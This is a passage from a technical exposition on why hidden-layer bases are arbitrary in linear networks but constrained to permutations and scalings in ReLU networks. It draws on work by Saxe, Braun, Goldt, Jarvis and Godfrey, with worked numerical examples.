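The output matrix in that example contains a 30 because it magnifies a tiny difference in hidden activity. Distorted hidden layers need large weights somewhere, so a preference for small weights rules them out. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) used Lagrange multipliers to prove this for the minimum weight-norm class, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

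Suppose every hidden unit is needed, so that $Q$ is square and invertible. The solutions with no weights on irrelevant or unobserved inputs are

$$W_1 = Q\sqrt S\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt S\,Q^{-1}.$$

Write $G = Q^\top Q$, and let $\operatorname{Tr}$ stand for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. $U$ and $V$ do not change lengths, so they drop out of the sum of squared weights:

$$\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 = \operatorname{Tr}\!\big[S\,(G + G^{-1})\big].$$

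$G$ is symmetric and stretches space along perpendicular directions by positive factors. Along a direction that $G$ stretches by $g$, $G + G^{-1}$ stretches by $g + 1/g$, which is at least 2 and equals 2 only when $g = 1$. The sum of squared weights is therefore at least twice the sum of the singular values. It reaches that minimum only if every factor is 1, which means $Q^\top Q = I$ and $Q$ is orthogonal.

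For a layer of ten units, this reduces the number of free directions from 100, for an arbitrary change of basis, to 45, for a rotation. In a wider layer, weights on irrelevant or unobserved inputs only add to the sum, so they are zero at the minimum.

With singular values 3 and 1, the minimum is 8. The table compares four networks that all compute the same $M$. The similarity matrices are for the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$.

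| Network | Hidden weight vectors | Rows of the similarity matrix | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ | $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ | 12 |
| Sheared student | $(1,1)$, $(0,1)$ | $(1,1)$, $(1,2)$ | 22 |
| Student with nearly identical activities | $(1,1)$, $(0,\,0.1)$ | $(1,1)$, $(1,\,1.01)$ | about 1,011 |
| Minimum weight-norm, turned 45 degrees | $(1.22,-0.71)$, $(1.22,\,0.71)$ | $(3,0)$, $(0,1)$ | 8 |

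The first three have three different similarity matrices. Every minimum weight-norm solution has the last one, whatever its angle, since

$$H^\top H = \sqrt S\,R_o^\top R_o\sqrt S = S = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights of the individual units remain arbitrary. If we rotate the layer by an angle $\varphi$, the first unit's weight vector is $(\sqrt3\cos\varphi,\,-\sin\varphi)$. This unit responds only to the first input at 0 degrees and only to the second at 90 degrees, and the angles in between give every possible mixture of the two. At 45 degrees, each student unit is 30 degrees from the line of the teacher's first unit and 60 degrees from that of the second, so neither student unit is aligned with a teacher unit unless we accept a very loose match.

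Other details are also fixed. At the minimum, $W_2^\top W_2 = W_1W_1^\top$, so each unit's outgoing weight vector is as long as its incoming one. Saxe and colleagues also show that, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the similarity matrix of the outputs is the square of the hidden one. In the example, the outputs $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have squared lengths 9 and 1, while the hidden activities have squared lengths 3 and 1. The hidden layer separates the two inputs in the same way as the output but less strongly, because the second weight matrix applies the same scaling again.

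The classification by Braun and colleagues covers only networks with two weight matrices. Saxe and colleagues analysed deeper networks in the case where all $L$ weight matrices contribute equally to each singular direction, so each matrix multiplies a direction by the $L$-th root of its singular value. In a network with four weight matrices and singular values 3 and 1, unit inputs along the two directions produce activity with squared lengths of 1.7 and 1 after the first matrix, 3 and 1 after the second, and 5.2 and 1 after the third. The same distinctions are present at every layer and grow stronger with depth, so this model has no division in which early layers represent fine distinctions and later layers represent broad ones.

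### When singular values are equal

With singular values 3 and 1, one can recover the singular directions from the similarity matrix because the layer stretches its input by a different amount along each, even though no unit has to represent them. If both singular values are 2, the similarity matrix is twice the identity for the two unit inputs, so any two perpendicular directions can serve as columns of $V$. The task then fixes only the plane that contains them.

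Such ties arise naturally. Saxe and colleagues use a dataset of four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with seven properties. All four grow, the two animals move, the two plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own, such as flying or petals. The singular values are in the ratio $\sqrt7 : \sqrt3 : 1 : 1$. The first direction is common to all the items, and the second separates animals from plants. The other two are tied, so although it is natural to read them as canary against salmon and oak against rose, any rotation of that pair is just as valid.

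Saxe and colleagues then added a property shared by the canary and the rose, such as bright colour. The animal-plant distinction remained, but the last two directions changed completely. One now separated the canary and rose from the salmon and oak, and the other separated the canary and oak from the salmon and rose. They present this as evidence that categories depend on the whole dataset. The change is so drastic because of the tie, which means that even a very faint extra property would have produced the same new pair.

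The similarity matrix also doesn't fully determine the function. The minimum weight-norm formula contains $V$ and $S$ but not $U$, so swapping the two outputs of $M$ changes the function but not the similarity matrix. Braun and colleagues describe hidden activity and function as dissociated in both directions, because networks can share either one without sharing the other.

### Random walks among optimal networks

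Braun and colleagues examined the effect of this freedom by letting networks drift through their optimal solutions. In the least-squares class, they nudged the weights at random, then used gradient descent and a correction step to return to an optimal solution. In the two minimum-norm classes, they let the rotation drift and computed the weights from it. The networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden units and 2 outputs, and learned 4 random examples. Each drift lasted 100 steps.

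The first measurement was linear predictivity, which is how accurately linear regression predicts one network's hidden activity from another's. Researchers often take a high score as a sign that two systems process information alike. Scores were slightly higher on average between networks with the same function, but they depended more on the class of solution. Activity in task-agnostic layers predicted activity in other layers well, even when the networks had different functions, while activity in task-specific layers predicted activity in task-agnostic ones badly, even when the function was the same.

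The ranks of the hidden activities explain this asymmetry. With four examples and two outputs, a task-agnostic layer can carry four independent directions of the training data, while a task-specific layer carries only the two relevant ones. Linear regression can discard the extra directions, but it cannot recover them from a layer that lacks them.

The second measurement, representational similarity analysis, correlates the distances between inputs in one hidden layer with the corresponding distances in another. If either network was task-agnostic, the correlation changed unpredictably during the walk, whether or not the functions matched. Between two task-specific networks it stayed constant, but it was below 1 between a minimum weight-norm network and a minimum representation-norm network with the same function, because their similarity matrices differ. The large swings are partly due to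 the small dataset, since four inputs give only six distances to correlate. Braun and colleagues say that exact outcomes depend on the task and settings, and they leave a systematic study to later work.

They also fitted a linear decoder to a network's hidden activity at the start of a walk and kept using it as the network drifted. The decoder's error rose quickly, although the network's output never changed. In the minimum weight-norm example, the best decoder at 0 degrees multiplies the two hidden activities by $\sqrt3$ and 1. After a quarter turn, the hidden activity for the input $(1,0)$ has moved from the first unit to the second, and the old decoder outputs about $(0,\,1.7)$ instead of $(3,0)$. The network still outputs $(3,0)$ because its outgoing weights turned too. A stable similarity matrix therefore does not guarantee that a fixed decoder, or a label attached to a single unit,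 stays correct.

### Noise in the inputs and noise in the weights

Braun and colleagues classify every optimal solution regardless of how a network reached it, so their classes do not predict which one training will produce. They asked instead whether the task-specific classes have any practical advantage.

Better generalisation does not require specialised hidden units. Among all networks that are optimal on the training data, those with the lowest error on a second dataset differ from $M$ only in how they map unobserved inputs. Requiring the lowest error restricts the product $W_2W_1$, but not how it is factored into the two layers.

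Robustness to input noise has the same limitation. If we add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every input entry, the expected loss rises by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2.$$

The least-squares solutions minimise this, and their similarity matrices can be almost anything. All four networks in the table have the same product of weight matrices, so they are equally sensitive to input noise. More generally, no criterion that depends only on the input-output map can favour one hidden basis over another.

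Noise in the weights does distinguish the networks, because it disturbs each layer separately. An error in an incoming weight reaches the output multiplied by the outgoing weights, and an error in an outgoing weight is multiplied by the hidden activity. With suitable noise levels in the two layers and $P$ training examples, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right),$$

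where $c$ is the same for all optimal solutions. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise this. For other noise levels, Braun and colleagues say that the result holds up to constant factors.

For the networks in the table, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every weight raises the expected squared error over the two inputs by about 0.16 in the minimum weight-norm network, 0.24 in the original teacher, 0.44 in the sheared student and 20 in the student with nearly identical activities. Because the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, the minimum weight-norm network also belongs to the minimum representation-norm class.

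Braun and colleagues suggest that a need for robustness to weight noise could explain why brains and artificial networks often develop similar representations. The theorem shows that such robustness would favour task-specific layers, but not that it shaped any real network. Robustness also would not favour specialised units, because rotating the minimum weight-norm network from 45 degrees to 0 would align both of its units with the teacher's without changing the expected error under weight noise.

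### The same questions for a ReLU network

Nobody has fully described the optimal solutions of general nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues tested their conclusions by simulation. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They then altered one trained network so that its hidden activity on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class. This constraint is much weaker than in the linear case, because the outputs could change as long as the highest-scoring class for each training image did not, and other images could even change class.

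For a stricter test, they trained networks from 8 random initialisations and altered each in four ways that keep the output the same:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number;
- adding units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights;
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies;
- changing the weights from unobserved input directions, such as a pixel that is black in every training image.

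The fourth alteration preserves the output only for inputs without an unobserved part, while the other three preserve it for every input. *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?* (Grant, Braun and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes ambiguities in nonlinear networks that held-out data can expose from those that no input can reveal.

The results matched the linear theory. With almost no noise, none of the alterations increased the test error. Input noise harmed only the networks whose weights from unobserved directions had been altered. Weight noise harmed the rescaled, enlarged and duplicated networks more than the originals, but it harmed the duplicated networks least of the three because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out.

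These alterations show that a ReLU network's similarity matrix can change while its function stays the same, but not that its units are as interchangeable as those of a linear network. After the first three alterations, every original unit remains and responds to the same inputs, at most with a different strength. *Parameter symmetries determine representational geometry in overparameterized nonlinear networks* (2026) shows that all known function-preserving changes affect hidden activity only through addition, duplication and scaling. None of these operations replaces two units with mixtures of the two, as the 45-degree rotation does in a linear layer.

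## What does training do to the units of a linear network, and can it make them specialise?

All optimal solutions of a linear network have the same training error, but only some have specialised units. The network's initial weights and how training changes them determine which solution it reaches.

### Identical updates in a linear committee

The linear soft committee machine is the simplest case, because its outgoing weights stay at 1 and only the incoming weights train. Goldt and colleagues train their students by online stochastic gradient descent, which draws a new random example at every step and moves the weights so as to reduce the error on it. If $\Delta$ is the student's output minus the label, $N$ the number of inputs and $\eta$ the learning rate, student unit $k$ changes by

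$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\, g'(\lambda_k)\,\Delta\, x.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the unit's sum $w_k \cdot x/\sqrt N$, and $g'(\lambda_k)$ is the slope of the unit's response at that sum. Two sigmoidal units with different sums generally have different slopes, so they receive different updates and a small initial difference between them can grow. The slope of a linear unit is always 1, so on each example all linear units receive the same update, and the difference between any two weight vectors keeps its initial value.

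Suppose the teacher's weight vectors are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the student's start at $(0.1,0)$ and $(0,0.1)$. The student's sum has to grow from $(0.1,0.1)$ to $(1,1)$, and each unit supplies half of the increase. The overlaps change as follows:

$$R_{\text{start}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad R_{\text{end}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.55 & 0.45 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

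Each student unit starts out pointing exactly along one teacher unit, and training turns it 39 degrees away. Biehl and colleagues' criterion would still count the student as specialised, because 0.55 exceeds 0.45, but that gap of 0.1 existed before training.

A linear committee can match its teacher unit by unit only if its starting weight vectors already differ exactly as the teacher's do. Starting weights of $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.5,0.5)$ meet this condition and end at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but choosing them requires knowing the teacher. Random starting weights almost never meet it. With 784 inputs and the small starting weights that Goldt and colleagues use for linear students, the initial overlap between a student unit and a teacher unit is typically below 0.01. If student and teacher have four units each and the teacher's are perpendicular, all sixteen overlaps are close to 0.25 after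 training.

### Why extra linear units increase the error

Goldt and colleagues used linear networks to test an explanation. They had added noise to the teacher's labels and found that the final error of a sigmoidal committee grew with the number of surplus student units. Specialisation was one possible cause, so they calculated the error for linear committees, which do not specialise. With $K$ student units and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, half the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs settles at

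$$\epsilon = \frac{\eta\sigma^2 K}{4 - 2\eta K}.$$

Single training runs with 784 inputs, a learning rate of 0.05 and $\sigma = 0.01$ agreed with this formula. At that learning rate, the error is about $0.013\,\sigma^2$ with one student unit, $0.071\,\sigma^2$ with five and $0.17\,\sigma^2$ with ten. The error doesn't depend on the number of teacher units. It grows with student size even without specialisation, so specialisation cannot be the whole explanation for sigmoidal networks.

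The formula follows from the identical updates. All $K$ weight vectors change by the same amount at each step, so their sum moves $K$ times as far as any one of them, and the committee behaves like a single linear unit with learning rate $\eta' = \eta K$. Let $q$ be the squared distance between the student's sum and the teacher's, divided by $N$. An average step reduces $q$ by $2\eta'q/N$, while the randomness of the examples and labels adds $\eta'^2(q+\sigma^2)/N$. The two effects balance when $q = \eta'\sigma^2/(2-\eta')$, and the error above is half this value. At a learning rate of 0.05, the formula diverges at 40 units, where $\eta'$ reaches 2 and the steps overshoot.

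One hidden unit is therefore the best choice for a linear committee at a given learning rate, no matter how many the teacher has. Goldt and colleagues found the same in simulations that reused a limited training set, with 4 or 50 examples per input dimension. They describe the extra weights as redundant parameters that pick up noise.

### Where the missing transition comes from

Goldt and colleagues cite *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) for the statement that linear networks have no specialisation transition. That paper analyses a student that knows the probability distribution of the teacher's weights. The student estimates the weights by averaging over all the teachers that could have produced the labels, each weighted by its probability, rather than by gradient descent. This is called Bayes-optimal learning. The analysis applies when the number of inputs is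 very large and both the number of hidden units and the ratio of examples to inputs are fixed.

In a committee with two hidden units that each output only a sign, and with normally distributed teacher weights, the student's estimates for the two units are identical until there are about 2.04 examples per input dimension, and then they separate. An appendix by Aubin and colleagues repeats the calculation for linear hidden units with equal outgoing weights and one output, which may then pass through any function. In this case, the fit to the labels depends only on the sum of the overlaps between student and teacher units, and the overlaps are all equal in the optimal estimate, however much data there is.

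This result arises because the labels depend only on the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, and nothing known in advance distinguishes one teacher unit from another. Given the sum, the best estimate of each of the $K$ weight vectors is the sum divided by $K$.

In their main text, Aubin and colleagues state more broadly that the transition is absent from multi-layer networks with linear activations. However, a network without a transition can still specialise. The teacher in the 45-degree example has an output layer that multiplies its two hidden units by 3 and 1. If the student has the same output layer, held fixed, only the teacher's first layer produces the correct labels. Gradient descent on the student's first layer then aligns both of its units with the teacher's from any starting point, with no sudden change at a critical amount of data.

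In this case, the fixed output layer determines the basis. If we instead give the student the rotated network's output matrix, its hidden units train towards the rotated weight vectors. The appendix therefore covers committees with one output and equal outgoing weights. It describes an average over possible teachers, whereas a trained network has one particular set of weights. The argument from identical updates gives a direct proof for gradient descent on these committees.

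### How rotating the start rotates the whole run

When both layers train, the units no longer receive identical updates. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and write $E = M - W_2W_1$ for the remaining error in the map. In the limit of very small steps, called gradient flow, the equations given by Wendin and Altafini reduce for two layers to

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top E, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = E\,W_1^\top.$$

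For a single unit with incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weights $v_j$, both written as columns, this means

$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = E^\top v_j, \qquad \frac{dv_j}{dt} = E\,w_j.$$

These equations are the same for every unit, and all units share the same $E$. Training therefore applies the same linear transformation to every unit's weights, which preserves any linear relation between them. If one unit's weights start as half of another's, they stay half. If they start as the sum of two other units' weights, they remain that sum. A unit whose incoming and outgoing weights all start at zero never becomes active.

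Now rotate the hidden layer at the start, so that the weight matrices are $R_oW_1$ and $W_2R_o^\top$. The product is unchanged and so is $E$. The gradient for the new first layer is

$$(W_2R_o^\top)^\top E = R_o\,W_2^\top E,$$

which is the old gradient after the same rotation. The second layer behaves likewise, so the new network remains a rotated copy of the old one throughout training. Wendin and Altafini prove this for linear networks of any depth, with a separate rotation for each hidden layer. The same cancellation works for gradient descent with ordinary step sizes, provided both networks see the same examples in the same order.

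The argument doesn't work for a general change of basis $Q$, because the new first layer's gradient would be $(Q^{-1})^\top W_2^\top E$, whereas a transformed copy would need $Q\,W_2^\top E$. Stretching or shearing the starting weights, unlike rotating them, can therefore change the course of training.

For example, let $M$ have diagonal entries 3 and 1, let all incoming weights start at zero, and let the outgoing matrix start at $0.01$ times the identity. Every matrix then stays diagonal, and the hidden weight vectors end near $(1.73,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both aligned with the teacher's. If we rotate the starting outgoing matrix by 45 degrees, the hidden layer ends in the rotated state, and neither unit aligns with the teacher's. Both runs have the same error throughout training, so we can't tell from the learning curve which network specialised.

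Starting weights usually come from a normal distribution with the same variance for every unit in a layer. Rotating the layer does not change this distribution, so the original and rotated starting weights are equally likely. Every rotation of the trained hidden layer is therefore equally likely too. Each run ends with one particular set of weight vectors, but across many runs no axis is more likely than another.

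### What small starting weights determine

Training does restrict the basis in other ways. From the gradient-flow equations, $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ change at the same rate, so the matrix

$$C = W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$$

never changes. Wendin and Altafini give the same conservation law for each hidden layer of a deeper network. The diagonal entries of $C$ compare the squared length of each unit's incoming weights with that of its outgoing weights. The other entries compare the inner products of two units' incoming weights and of their outgoing weights.

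If all the weights start close to zero, $C$ starts and stays close to zero, so $W_1W_1^\top \approx W_2^\top W_2$. A network that then reaches zero error is close to the minimum weight-norm class of Braun and colleagues, whose members differ only by a rotation. With ten hidden units, all of them needed, there are 100 free directions. The symmetric matrix $C$ fixes 55 of them, and the remaining 45 are rotational. Training from small weights can therefore select one similarity matrix without selecting a basis.

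Saxe and colleagues' exact solution contains this leftover rotation explicitly. With $M = USV^\top$, the weights at time $t$ are

$$W_1 = R_o\sqrt{A(t)}\,V^\top, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{A(t)}\,R_o^\top,$$

where $A(t)$ is diagonal and its entries grow from near zero to the singular values in $S$. Jarvis and colleagues use the same change of variables in their appendix, and call the rotation in it an arbitrary orthogonal matrix. The solution assumes that the weights already have this form at the start. They usually do not, but Jarvis and colleagues note that in experiments networks quickly come close to it.

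Each entry $a$ of $A$ follows its own equation, $da/dt = 2a(s-a)$, where $s$ is the matching singular value. Starting from $a = 0.0001$, the direction with singular value 3 is half learned at time 1.7 and the one with singular value 1 at time 4.6, so the network learns them one after the other. In the network rotated by 45 degrees, both hidden units contribute to each direction. At time 3 their weight vectors are about $(1.22,-0.14)$ and $(1.22,0.14)$, both nearly parallel to the first direction, and they end at $(1.22,-0.71)$ and $(1.22,0.71)$.

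Random starts can produce specialised units by luck. In this two-unit task, both units pass Tian's alignment test with a tolerance of 0.1 only if the rotation is within 3.3 degrees of a multiple of 90, which happens in about 7% of runs from small Gaussian weights. The chance that one of the two units carries more than 90% of a given singular direction is about 41%. With ten units, the chance that any unit does so is below 1 in 10,000. The claim that linear networks do not specialise is therefore too strong for very small networks, but a good approximation for larger ones.

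The conserved matrix also helps explain why adding hidden units to linear networks did not change the final error when Goldt and colleagues trained both layers. In sigmoidal networks, adding units reduced the error because several student units aligned with the same teacher unit and averaged out the noise. Goldt and colleagues suggest that linear networks cannot do this because they do not specialise.

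However, a linear network can average without specialising. In one experiment, Goldt and colleagues fixed the student's outgoing weights at $1/K$ and trained only the first layer. The error fell as they added units. The resulting weights were also a stable point when both layers were trained, but training from small random weights did not reach it.

The learning rate explains this pattern more directly. To a good approximation, a linear network's output changes during training as though the learning rate were $\eta$ times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. That sum is $K$ in the ordinary committee and $1/K$ when the outgoing weights are $1/K$. When both layers train from small weights, the sum is independent of $K$, because the near-zero $C$ ties it to the strength of the learned map. As $K$ grows, the error rises in the first case, falls in the second and stays constant in the third.

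### Penalties and optimisers that single out axes

A training method can prefer one basis over its rotations only if it treats the coordinates of the hidden layer individually, which the most common penalty, on the sum of all squared weights, doesn't do. Wendin and Altafini show that this L2 penalty, with strength $\gamma$, subtracts $\gamma$ times each weight from its rate of change, and this subtraction commutes with rotations. The penalty also makes $C$ shrink in proportion to $e^{-2\gamma t}$, so it gradually removes the stretching and shearing left by uneven starting weights but leaves the rotation free.

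The table compares four penalties on minimum weight-norm networks that all compute the $M$ with diagonal entries 3 and 1. The networks differ only in the rotation of their hidden layer.

| Penalty | 0 degrees | 45 degrees | 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights, all units equal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Squared weights, second unit counted double | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Absolute values of the weights (L1) | 5.5 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
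| Squared incoming length times squared outgoing length, summed over units | 10 | 8 | 10 |

If the L2 penalty on the second unit is doubled, the total penalty is smallest when the first unit carries the stronger singular direction. The paper by Bao and colleagues on linear autoencoders uses this idea in one of its two methods. If every hidden unit has a different L2 penalty, the best solution has one principal component per unit, in order of variance. Their other method is a form of nested dropout, in which the network must reconstruct the input from its first unit alone, from its first two, and so on, so the first unit has to carry the first component.

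Bao and colleagues also found that gradient descent approaches these ordered solutions slowly, and more slowly for larger hidden layers. The two-unit example suggests one reason. The penalty at angle $\varphi$ exceeds its minimum by

$$2(\gamma_2 - \gamma_1)(s_1 - s_2)\sin^2\varphi,$$

where $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the units' penalty strengths and $s_1$ and $s_2$ the singular values. If the two strengths or the two singular values are close, there is little to gain from rotating the layer. If the singular values are equal, there is nothing to gain, and the basis remains free.

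An L1 penalty favours weight vectors with many zeros, much like Thurstone's simple structure. In the example this selects 0 or 90 degrees, which determines the two axes but not which unit gets which axis. The penalty selects these axes only because the singular directions lie along the input and output coordinates. When they don't, it favours a compromise between the map's singular directions and the coordinates used to record the data.

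Requiring hidden activity to be non-negative can also fix the axes, depending on the data. If one input produces hidden activity $(1,0)$ and another $(0,1)$, any rotation other than a swap of the units gives a negative value somewhere. If the activities are $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, we can rotate the layer by up to 26 degrees either way without making any value negative.

The wiring can also determine the axes. In a diagonal linear network, each hidden unit connects to only one input and one output. The units can be rescaled but not mixed, because mixing would require connections that the network lacks. Such a network can learn only maps that treat each input separately, so its designer decides what each unit stands for before training begins.

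A training method can single out axes without making units specialise. Ordinary dropout switches off random hidden units at each training step. For a linear network with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, this has the same average effect as the penalty in the last row of the table. That penalty is lowest at 45 degrees, where both units contribute equally, so losing either does the least harm.

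The optimiser Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This scaling is applied weight by weight, so it does not commute with a rotation. In the idealised limit, every weight moves the same distance at each step. Suppose a network with one input, two hidden units and one output is trained to multiply by 1, and the first unit's two weights start at 0.01 and the second's at 0.001. Gradient descent preserves this ratio of ten between the weights, so the first unit ends up contributing 99% of the output. With equal steps, the units grow at the same pace and end up contributing 51% and 49%, so here the optimiser's dependence on the hidden layer's axes spreads the output across the units instead of concentrating it in one.

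Even when a penalty gives each unit its own direction, that direction may not match a teacher unit's. If the minimum weight-norm network at 45 degrees had generated the labels, $M$ would be the same and an L1 or unequal L2 penalty would produce the same student as before, with one unit 30 degrees and the other 60 degrees from the nearest teacher unit. Under these penalties, the student depends on the teacher only through $M$, so its units match the teacher's only if the teacher happens to satisfy the same criterion.

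### One unit that learns before the other

Jarvis and colleagues make a linear network specialise by choosing its starting weights, without any penalty. They train a network with two hidden units and one output by gradient descent with small steps. They treat each unit as a separate pathway from input to output and ask whether one can finish learning before the other begins. If so, the second unit stays inactive and the network has specialised in their sense.

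The important quantity is a unit's imbalance, $\lambda$, the square of its outgoing weight minus the squared length of its incoming weights. This is a diagonal entry of $C$ with the opposite sign, so it stays constant during training. For a pathway learning a target of strength $s$ from uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the speed depends on

$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}.$$

A larger imbalance therefore makes learning faster. The two pathways share the remaining error, so whatever the faster one learns slows the other down. Jarvis and colleagues call the network specialised if the slower pathway always stays at least one pass through the data away from starting to learn. They found specialised networks where the faster unit's imbalance was large relative to the slower unit's. Raising the slower unit's imbalance hindered specialisation.

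The derivation assumes that, early in training, each unit's incoming weights line up with the direction the task requires. Jarvis and colleagues also consider only units whose outgoing weights start larger than their incoming ones, because other research links the reverse case to training that barely changes the features. They had no complete formula for the slower pathway, so they computed its progress numerically.

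In one special case we can find the outcome exactly. If the incoming weights of both units start at zero, training applies the same linear transformation to both, so their weights stay in the ratio of their starting outgoing weights. A unit's contribution to the output is the product of its outgoing and incoming weights, which grows with the square of that ratio. The first unit's final share is therefore

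$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}.$$

With starting outgoing weights of 1 and 0.5, the imbalances are 1 and 0.25, and the first unit produces 80% of the output. With weights of 1 and 0.1, it produces 99%. This agrees with the finding that specialisation depends on relative imbalance. The change from shared to specialised is gradual in this case, so the boundary depends on how small a contribution we treat as zero.

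Now suppose the outgoing weights start at 1 and 0. The second unit never becomes active, and the first produces the whole output. If we rotate this start by 45 degrees, both outgoing weights start at 0.71 and each unit produces half the output. The two networks compute the same function throughout training, by the rotation argument, so they learn equally fast. The speed advantage of an unbalanced start therefore does not depend on concentrating the imbalance in one unit.

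The result of Jarvis and colleagues contradicts the claim that linear networks never specialise, if we use the word in their sense. It does not show that a student's units come to match a teacher's, because their task is a single weighted sum, which any number of teacher units could have produced, so there are no particular units to match. The result is also consistent with Tian's reason for the claim, that one subspace has many bases. The data and the error are identical for the specialised network and its rotated copy, and the difference between them comes entirely from the starting weights.

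## Why does a ReLU layer resist a change of basis?

The rotated student in the 45-degree example matches its teacher because its outgoing weights reverse the rotation of its hidden layer. If we apply a ReLU to every hidden unit in both networks and keep the weights, the match breaks down. On the input $(1,2)$, the teacher's sums are 1 and 2. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the output is still $(3,2)$. The student's sums are about $-0.71$ and $2.12$. Its ReLUs turn the negative sum into zero, and the output becomes

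$$\left(\frac{3\times 2.12}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{2.12}{\sqrt2}\right) = (4.5,\ 1.5).$$

Retraining the output layer can't fix this. On the input $(1.5,1.5)$ the student's sums are 0 and 2.12, so its hidden activity is the same as on $(1,2)$. The teacher's outputs for these two inputs are $(4.5,1.5)$ and $(3,2)$, and no output layer can produce both from the same hidden activity.

The two networks still give the same output wherever all four sums are positive. On $(2,1)$, for example, both output $(6,1)$. They also match where all four units are off, because both outputs are then zero. Together, these regions cover a quarter of the plane.

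### Changes of basis that pass through a ReLU

A change of basis $Q$ leaves a ReLU network's function intact if the next layer can undo it after the ReLUs. This requires a second invertible matrix $B$ such that, for every vector of sums $z$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Qz) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

We can then replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2B^{-1}$. Every invertible $Q$ qualifies without the ReLUs, with $B = Q$, but once the ReLUs are included we can rule out almost all of these matrices by checking a few test vectors. Let $e_j$ be the vector with 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and let $q_{ij}$ be the entry of $Q$ in row $i$ and column $j$.

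- For $z = -e_j$, the right side is zero. The left side is zero only if column $j$ of $Q$ has no negative entries.
- For $z = e_j$, the left side is therefore column $j$ of $Q$, and the right side is column $j$ of $B$. So $B = Q$.
- For $z = e_j - e_k$, the right side is again column $j$ of $Q$, and row $i$ of the equation reads $\max(0,\ q_{ij} - q_{ik}) = q_{ij}$. If $q_{ij}$ is positive, $q_{ik}$ must be zero.

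Each row of $Q$ therefore has at most one nonzero entry. Since $Q$ is invertible, each row and each column has exactly one, and it is positive, so $Q$ can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Every such matrix qualifies, because $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0,z)$ for positive $c$.

The 45-degree rotation does not commute with ReLU because it has a negative entry. The shear $A$ with rows $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ has no negative entries, but it does not commute with ReLU either. For $z = (1,-1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(Az)$ is $(0,0)$, while $A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $(1,0)$.

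For a layer of ten units, the changes of basis that a ReLU layer allows have 10 free directions, one scale per unit, compared with 100 in a linear layer. The only rotations allowed are those that reorder the units. Minimising the sum of squared weights over the allowed changes leaves 45 free directions in a linear layer, but in a ReLU layer it fixes the scale of each unit and leaves only their order free. If a unit's incoming weights $w$ are multiplied by $c$ and its outgoing weights $v$ are divided by $c$, their contribution to the sum is $c^2\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2/c^2$, which is smallest when the two rescaled vectors are equally long.

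Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, proved a version for other activation functions. Suppose $\sigma$ is neither constant nor linear and has a well-defined slope $\sigma'$ everywhere except at finitely many points. If $\sigma(Qz) = B\sigma(z)$ for all $z$, we can compare how row $i$ of each side changes with $z_j$:

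$$\sigma'\Big(\sum_k q_{ik}z_k\Big)\,q_{ij} = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

If row $i$ of $Q$ had nonzero entries in columns $j$ and $k$, we could vary $z_k$ alone. The right side would stay constant, so the slope on the left would be constant too, and $\sigma$ would be linear. Therefore $Q$ can only reorder and rescale the units, and the activation function determines which scales are possible.

| Activation function | Allowed changes of basis |
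|---|---|
| None (linear units) | any invertible matrix |
| ReLU | reordering and positive scales |
| Leaky ReLU (a different, nonzero slope for negative sums) | reordering and positive scales |
| Sigmoid $e^z/(1+e^z)$ | reordering only |
| Power $z^d$ with $d \ge 2$ | reordering and nonzero scales |

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) likewise notes that reordering hidden units leaves the network's output unchanged for every activation function, while continuous rescaling generally changes the output for sigmoidal ones.

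These results are about exact equality. When a layer is nearly linear, a change of basis can leave the network's output almost unchanged. For example, with leaky ReLUs whose negative slope is 0.9, the rotated student outputs $(3.15, 1.95)$ on $(1,2)$, while the teacher outputs $(3,2)$.

Godfrey and colleagues checked the result on a small convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. After training it, they transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that layer, and trained the rest for another 50 passes through the data. Random reordering and rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did.

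### Creases in the output

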